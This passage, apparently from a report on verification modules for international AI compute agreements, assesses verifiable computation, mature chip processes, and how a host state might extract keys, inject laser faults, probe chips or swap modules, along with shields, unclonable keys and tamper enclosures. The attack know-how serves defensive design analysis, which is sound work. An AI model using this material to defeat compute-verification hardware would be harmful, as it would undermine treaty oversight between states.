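Wahby and colleagues designed Zebra, a system that checks every result. An advanced chip from an untrusted factory, the prover, performs the computation and proves that it did so correctly. An older trusted chip, the verifier, checks the proof.

The computation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier asks the prover questions based on random numbers, and the answers reduce a claim about one layer's results to a claim about the layer before it. This continues back to the inputs, which the verifier can check itself. For *d* layers with *G* operations each and |*y*| outputs, using a number system with |*F*| elements, a false result passes with a probability below

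(⌈log₂|*y*|⌉ + 5*d* log₂*G*) / |*F*|

With 20 layers of 16,384 operations and 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, this is about 6 in 10¹⁶, however much computing power the prover has.

The verifier saves less than this might suggest, because it still has to process all the inputs and outputs. If half the operations are multiplications, computing the example directly takes about 164,000 multiplications, while the verifier needs about 100,000 by the formula in *Verifiable ASICs*.

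In simulations with a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover, Zebra roughly matched direct computation on the trusted chip for a 1,024-point number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. It was two to three times better on larger transforms, and about twice as good for several hundred parallel elliptic-curve operations, which some encryption methods use. The verifier used nearly all the energy. In the largest transform, its calculations used 17,000 microjoules, compared with 150 for the prover's.

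Zebra needs a technology gap of more than a decade, and its advantage shrinks as the trusted chip gets newer. 28 nm is now old enough to meet that requirement, but if the energy gap is only about a factor of four, as in the first table, it is unlikely to offset the prover's overhead. Wahby and colleagues say that even when Zebra breaks even, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the advanced chip without a proof.

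The method is also poorly suited to hashing, because hashes mix and rearrange individual bits, and expressing those steps as additions and multiplications makes the computation much larger. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, but they round their results, which Zebra's exact number system does not do.

The verifier also consumes data prepared in advance. At 10,000 runs per second and 10,000 bytes per run, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day before someone has to deliver a new one. Zebra's comparison of resource use leaves out the work of preparing this data because it assumes that many verifiers share it. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, includes that work for a successor called Giraffe and still finds cases where using an untrusted prover is worthwhile.

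### A nuclear inspection at 1 MHz

The radiation detector that Kütt and Glaser built around an Apple IIe avoids most of these problems because its job is so small.

The detector turns each gamma ray into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. An analogue circuit holds the peak while a converter turns it into an 8-bit number, and the 6502 processor then adds one to the count for that energy. Each pulse takes about 50 microseconds to process. At the expected rate of 2,000 pulses per second, the device collects its 262,144 pulses in a little over two minutes.

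The program then merges the 256 energy channels into 12 bins and compares them with a template recorded from a genuine item:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

*M*ᵢ is the measured count in bin *i* and *T*ᵢ is the count in the template. A large total means the measurement differs from the template. Kütt and Glaser tested 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the two groups separated clearly. Their program takes about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

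The processor's job is small because the analogue circuit reduces each pulse to one number before it reaches the processor, and because the inspectors ask only one yes-or-no question. The processor receives about 16,000 bits per second, while a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 25 million times as much. Kütt and Glaser's previous prototype did a similar job with a processor running Linux at 866 MHz, so much of the simplification came from removing things the task didn't need.

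This design might work for a power sensor, though not for a network tap. A meter that records a 16-bit reading a thousand times per second produces the same 16,000 bits per second, so a very simple chip made on almost any process could log an AI server's power use. The log would reveal much less than a network tap about what the server is doing. Inspectors would also have to check the converter that turns voltages into numbers, which is a separate commercial chip in Kütt and Glaser's device.

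### Factories and masks

Mature processes are available in many more places than the newest ones. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues counted 13 top-end factories in five countries and expected only four to be able to make chips at 14 nm or beyond. For mature nodes, a buyer can choose among TSMC and UMC in Taiwan, SMIC and Hua Hong in China, GlobalFoundries in the US, Germany and Singapore, and several smaller companies, including SkyWater in the US, whose 130 nm process has the open design kit mentioned earlier. The US and China can therefore each order a module at home, and a third country could make one for both.

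More factories also make it easier to use the two-processor arrangement described earlier. Wahby and colleagues note that the arrangement gives no protection if the factories collude, which they consider a real possibility when so few can make advanced chips. At mature nodes, the parties could choose factories under rival governments. But each factory has its own cell library, so the parties would have to inspect two layouts.

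A full set of masks for the newest processes already cost several million dollars in 2016. For mature nodes, a set costs roughly $100,000 at 180 nm and $1 million to $2 million at 28 nm. Spread over a million modules, that is between 10 cents and $2 each, but over 10,000 modules it is between $10 and $200 each. The parties also have to pay for new masks whenever they revise the circuit.

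## What larger features mean for tamper resistance

A verification module operates in the host state's data centre, and the host has the strongest reason to tamper with it. The host's laboratories may have the same microscopes and ion beams as the inspectors. If the parties publish the design, the host also has the layout file and can practise on spare copies. Courbon suggested using the overnight images of the 45 nm chip both to check that a chip is authentic and to find the registers an attacker would target with a laser.

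*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for devices that are fully open source and resist tampering even by states. A device can meet both demands only if its protection still works against someone who knows the whole design.

### Stealing the key, changing the chip or swapping it

The host could extract the module's secret key and use it to forge certificates on an ordinary computer. This works even if the module breaks in the process, as long as the host can pass off the loss as a malfunction.

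The host could also change how the installed chip behaves. It might cut a wire, or disturb the chip just as it checks a signature so that it accepts unapproved firmware. The chip has to keep working after either attack.

Finally, the host could swap the module for a look-alike that reports whatever the host wants. A published design on an old process makes this easier, because many states have a factory that could make an altered copy. But if the original proves its identity with a secret key, the copy needs that key too. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers aren't secure against an adversary. They expect identities based on a private key, or on physical differences between chips, to take one to three years to develop.

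### How finely the tools can work

In contact probing, the attacker puts a needle on a wire and reads its voltage while the chip runs. Most wires are too small for a needle, but a focused ion beam can uncover one and build a larger contact on it. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) calls such attacks expensive to carry out but difficult to prevent. The beam can also cut wires or add new ones. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) puts the beam's precision at about 2.5 nm and the cost of an attack at over $100,000. At that time, nobody had publicly disclosed such an attack on a phone's main processor.

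Optical probing needs no contact. An infrared laser shines through the back of the chip, and the reflected light varies slightly with the electrical state of the transistors. According to *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), the resolution is about 1 µm, or 200 nm with a solid immersion lens.

Laser fault injection uses light to disturb a circuit rather than read it. A well-placed pulse can flip a single bit. The equipment described in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) produces a spot as small as 1.5 µm across.

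The table compares these figures with the size of the circuit. It uses the earlier estimate of 1,000 feature squares per cell at mature nodes and the H100's average density for the newest process. The last row assumes that the narrowest wires are as wide as the length in the node's name at mature nodes and 15 nm wide on the H100.

| | 180 nm | 90 nm | 28 nm | H100's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
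| Area of an average cell | 32 µm² | 8.1 µm² | 0.8 µm² | 0.08 µm² |
| Cells under a 1 µm probing spot | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cells under a 200 nm probing spot | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Cells under a 1.5 µm laser fault spot | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | 22 |
| Ion-beam steps across the narrowest wire | 72 | 36 | 11 | 6 |

An ion beam is fine enough for every process in the table, so an older process only gives the attacker more room for error. The node matters more for optical attacks. At 90 nm, a plain infrared lens can pick out part of a single cell. At 28 nm, its spot is about as large as the cell, and the attacker may need the better lens or more attempts. On the H100's process, even the better lens barely separates neighboring cells.

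### Attacks from 350 nm to current processors

Researchers have shown optical attacks across the whole mature range. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* describes reading encryption keys from a 60 nm FPGA. The designers had split each key into several random shares, a common defence against attackers who can observe only a few signals at a time. But a laser image shows the contents of all the registers at once, so the team read every share and recovered the bits without error. An earlier team used optical probing to break the protection of a 28 nm FPGA's configuration file.

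*A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) cites precise laser faults on a 350 nm microcontroller in 2010 and reports that later work has confirmed the method on modern chips. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* reproduces single-bit faults on a 90 nm microcontroller, and *AFIA* (2022) demonstrates laser faults on a Kintex-7, a 28 nm FPGA. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026), researchers reopened a locked debugging port on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller by combining laser faults with images of the faint light that transistors emit.

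Researchers disagree about how well optical attacks work on the newest processes. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that at 7 nm and below, optical tools can hardly see individual gates, even with a solid immersion lens. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* replies that comparing node names with optical resolution is misleading. Failure-analysis laboratories already use optical probing at 10 nm, and an attacker doesn't need to isolate one transistor as long as a stored 0 looks different from a stored 1. However, its evidence comes from an FPGA, where registers have a lot of space around them, and a densely packed chip would be harder to read. Courbon similarly argues that a laser spot doesn't have to be as small as a cell to fault it alone, because a weak pulse can affect only the cell at the centre of the spot.

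Attackers can also avoid the small features. The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail, which extracts the key used to verify that Intel's server processors are secure. It works on every Intel processor that currently supports the company's main protection for cloud computing. The attack targets the connection between processor and memory, so transistor size makes no difference. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) shows how researchers used laser imaging to locate particular circuits in a 14 nm Intel 600 series chipset. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification.

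A 90 nm module is therefore easier to attack than a 28 nm one, but a state could attack either. Moving to the newest process would make optical attacks harder but would not stop other kinds of attack, and inspectors could no longer check the whole chip.

### What publishing the layout gives away

The experiments on the 60 nm FPGA also give a rough estimate of how much a secret layout adds to the cost of an attack. When the researchers knew where the key registers were, they needed 65 minutes to read a key split into three shares. Without that knowledge, they had to image all the registers at several points in the calculation, which took 24 hours for a key split into two shares. At the $300 per hour that a laboratory charges for the microscope and an operator, the two attacks cost $325 and $7,200. Both figures exclude the work of preparing the chip and come from experiments in which the researchers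 could stop its clock whenever they wanted.

Keeping the layout secret would therefore add about a day and $7,000 to an attack. That might matter to a commercial pirate but would not matter to a state, which could also find the registers by taking apart a spare module, as the inspectors do. Secrecy is more useful against many weaker attackers. Hepp and colleagues accordingly consider whether a design is open, partly open or closed when they score the severity of attacks based on reverse engineering.

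### Disguised cells and locked circuits

One way chip designers make reverse engineering harder is to disguise the standard cells so that a NAND gate looks exactly like a NOR gate. *Digital IP Protection Using Threshold Voltage Control* (Davis, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier versions that used fake vias. These increased a cell's power use by about 500% and its area by about 400%. Even with 5% of the gates disguised, test circuits used 80% more power.

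Davis and colleagues instead vary the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. These differences hardly show in electron microscope images. Some inputs of each gate are dummies, and a seven-input gate with two dummies on each side has 1,296 possible settings that all look the same. In simulations at 65 nm, the disguised circuits were 25% smaller than ordinary ones and used 30% less dynamic power, so area and power are not strong arguments against the disguise.

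Disguised cells in a shared module would stop inspectors from verifying it. If the parties keep the settings secret, nobody outside the design team can tell what the circuit does. If they publish the settings, attackers can read them too, and inspectors still can't confirm that the factory used them. Davis and colleagues count it as an advantage that an attacker wouldn't notice the disguise, but inspectors worry about trojans that go unnoticed in the same way. A module's designers should avoid disguised cells and remove the accidental look-alikes described earlier.

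Logic locking is a little more compatible with inspection. The designer adds gates that make the circuit work correctly only when it receives a secret key. The parties could publish the locked layout and compare it with the chip, but the layout doesn't show the key, and inspectors would need it to judge the design. The key is also another secret to protect. *AFIA* uses faults to recover such keys, and *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) warns that optical probing can read them while the chip runs.

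Some design features help the inspector instead. Davis and colleagues mention filler cells covered with a sheet of metal, which make the chip highly reflective. If a factory replaces some of these cells with extra gates, that part of the chip looks darker, and this check works just as well when everyone knows about it.

### Protection on the chip itself

A shield is a dense layer of wires above the circuit. An active shield carries a test signal, and the chip raises an alarm if someone cuts a wire. Inspectors can check a shield like any other metal layer, but they then have one more layer to remove and image. An older process also makes the shield coarser, which leaves more room for a beam with a precision of 2.5 nm to pass between two wires.

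A shield on top of the chip also doesn't stop a laser aimed at its back. Many chips leave the back of the silicon exposed, which allows optical probing without opening the package. The infrared checks of installed chips discussed earlier need the same exposed back. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* suggests an opaque coating that interacts with the transistors, so that the chip can detect its removal. Such a coating would also block the inspector's camera, so the parties would have to choose between this protection and checking every installed module from behind.

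They could still add temperature sensors, which respond to the heat of the laser, and voltage regulators inside the chip, which make one type of laser imaging harder. Both are partly analogue circuits, so checking cell types alone would not cover them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that the chip perform important steps several times and compare the results to detect injected faults. Knowing about the repetition doesn't let an attacker switch it off. However, the repetition adds cells to inspect, and equipment with two or more independent laser spots can sometimes fault two copies of a step at once. Designers could limit the extra inspection by repeating only the steps that check signatures and release data.

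### Keys that no layout file contains

A published design doesn't have to reveal any keys. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and Sánchez-Azqueta, 2024) describes circuits that derive a key from tiny random differences between chips. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 at power-on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip can recreate the key when needed instead of storing it, so taking apart an unpowered chip doesn't reveal the key the way reading a stored copy would.

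When the chip uses the key, however, the key passes through wires and registers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an attacker could read it there by contact or optical probing. This type of key protects a module much better when the module is off than when it is running.

The designer and the factory could also cheat by making a key predictable when it is meant to be random. Inspectors can check the circuit for this and test whether keys from many sample chips look random. Each module could create its key after installation, so that the factory can't know it in advance, with both parties present to record the public half. Baker and colleagues add that an untrusted designer should not keep the usual power to sign firmware updates, and that the parties need a way to cancel stolen keys.

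A module can go further and hold its key only in memory that loses its contents without power. It cuts the power at any sign of intrusion, which erases the key. But an ordinary power failure also erases the key, and inspectors then have to register the module again. A small battery makes this less frequent.

### Modules with nothing worth stealing

Some modules may not need a lasting secret. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on network taps like Cankaya's, which could use the keyless hashes described earlier. The inspecting state would have to receive the hashes over a line it can watch from end to end, since anyone can compute a hash of false data. Keyless hashes remove the threat of key extraction but make physical control of the cable more important.

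If the module does need to sign its records, it can replace its key every few minutes and erase the old one. A thief who obtains the current key then can't rewrite earlier records but could forge later ones, so the inspecting state also needs to notice when a module goes missing.

Reading the key from the 60 nm FPGA took at least 65 minutes, on a chip that the team had removed from its package and mounted on a special board. If a module has to respond to an unpredictable challenge every minute, missed responses would reveal its absence long before the attacker had the key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a similar signal that each device sends regularly to report that all is well. The host could still blame a gap on a power failure, so the parties should agree to send any module with an unexplained gap to the laboratory.

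Repeated visits help against look-alikes and altered chips, which have to stay in place to be useful. Suppose inspectors check a random 5% of the modules each month, and a check always reveals a swap. A single swapped module then has a 54% chance of going undetected for a year (0.95¹²), and ten swapped modules have about a 0.2% chance of all going undetected. The visits don't help against a host that swaps in a false module for an afternoon and then puts the original back.

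*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that an attacker can perfect a method in secret on replicas. A published design lets the attacker make those replicas exact. But the attack on the installed module still has to work without leaving a trace, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that the defender can keep adding ways to detect it.

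### Moving the protection to the enclosure

A chip that is easy to read may be acceptable if the host can't reach it. The parties would seal the module in a box that shows signs of tampering or responds to it. Inspectors would examine sample chips before the chips are sealed in, and the host would see only the box.

A tamper-evident enclosure records an intrusion for inspectors to find later. It can be as simple as a seal that is hard to copy. Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of such enclosures. A tamper-responsive enclosure acts immediately. Its walls contain a fine mesh of conductors, and a circuit inside constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Other sensors may detect light, radiation or sudden changes in temperature and voltage. If a measurement changes too much, the circuit erases the keys, and in some designs it also destroys the chip.

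*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes deriving the key from the electrical properties of the mesh in the wall, so that drilling through the mesh changes the key. This method needs no battery, but recreating the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds, so the proposal uses both.

Both states have to be able to trust each of these parts, so they now also have to inspect the mesh, the sensors, the battery and the circuit that triggers the alarm. The mesh is the easiest to inspect, because tracks on circuit-board material are typically around a tenth of a millimetre wide and show up under an ordinary microscope. The alarm circuit could go on the module's own chip, where inspectors already examine every layer.

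The tamper response needs more care, because a state that could trigger it remotely could disable a rival's data centre. Petrie and colleagues list resistance to this kind of mass attack among their requirements, along with a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the enclosure erases only the module's key and leaves the accelerator alone, a false alarm leads to a visit from inspectors rather than the loss of a $30,000 chip.

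The parties also have to decide what to put inside the box. A box around the module alone is small and has to shed little heat, about 5 W for the 130 nm encryption circuit described earlier, but the host can tamper with the cables outside it and feed the module false data. Enclosing the accelerator as well prevents this, but the box then has to shed up to 1,200 W. Petrie and colleagues calculate that 2 cm of copper on top of an H100-sized chip would add 42 °C at 700 W. Staff also can't open the box for repairs without triggering its tamper response. Ansari considers a single enclosed processor easier to harden than security circuits spread across an accelerator, but notes that it creates a single point of failure.

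### Could a state open the box?

The best commercial enclosures have a good public record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. The makers reveal little about how the protection works, so that record may depend partly on secrecy. A shared module would have to give up that secrecy, because both states need to examine the enclosure.

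Experts are pessimistic about resisting stronger attackers. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judged that they likely can. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every hardware security module it had got hold of. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a tamper-proof module for storing AI models as something to develop. Scher and Thiergart give tamper-proof chips a medium chance of success within one to five years. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doubts that full assurance against a highly capable state will come soon, if ever. These are all judgements rather than test results, and the most capable attackers don't publish their results.

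For that reason, the working draft assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment while it is in use. Most data centres already have cameras, though the inspecting state would need to trust the recordings. With this monitoring, even imperfect seals are useful. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but secretly breaking those on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would probably be difficult.

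If every module has its own key, breaking one module lets the host forge only that module's records. To hide a large training run, the host would have to repeat the attack on hundreds or thousands of modules while the cameras are running, although one broken module might be enough to smuggle out a model. The cost of each attack therefore matters as much as whether the attack is possible, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of what it would cost a state to attack a modern enclosure.
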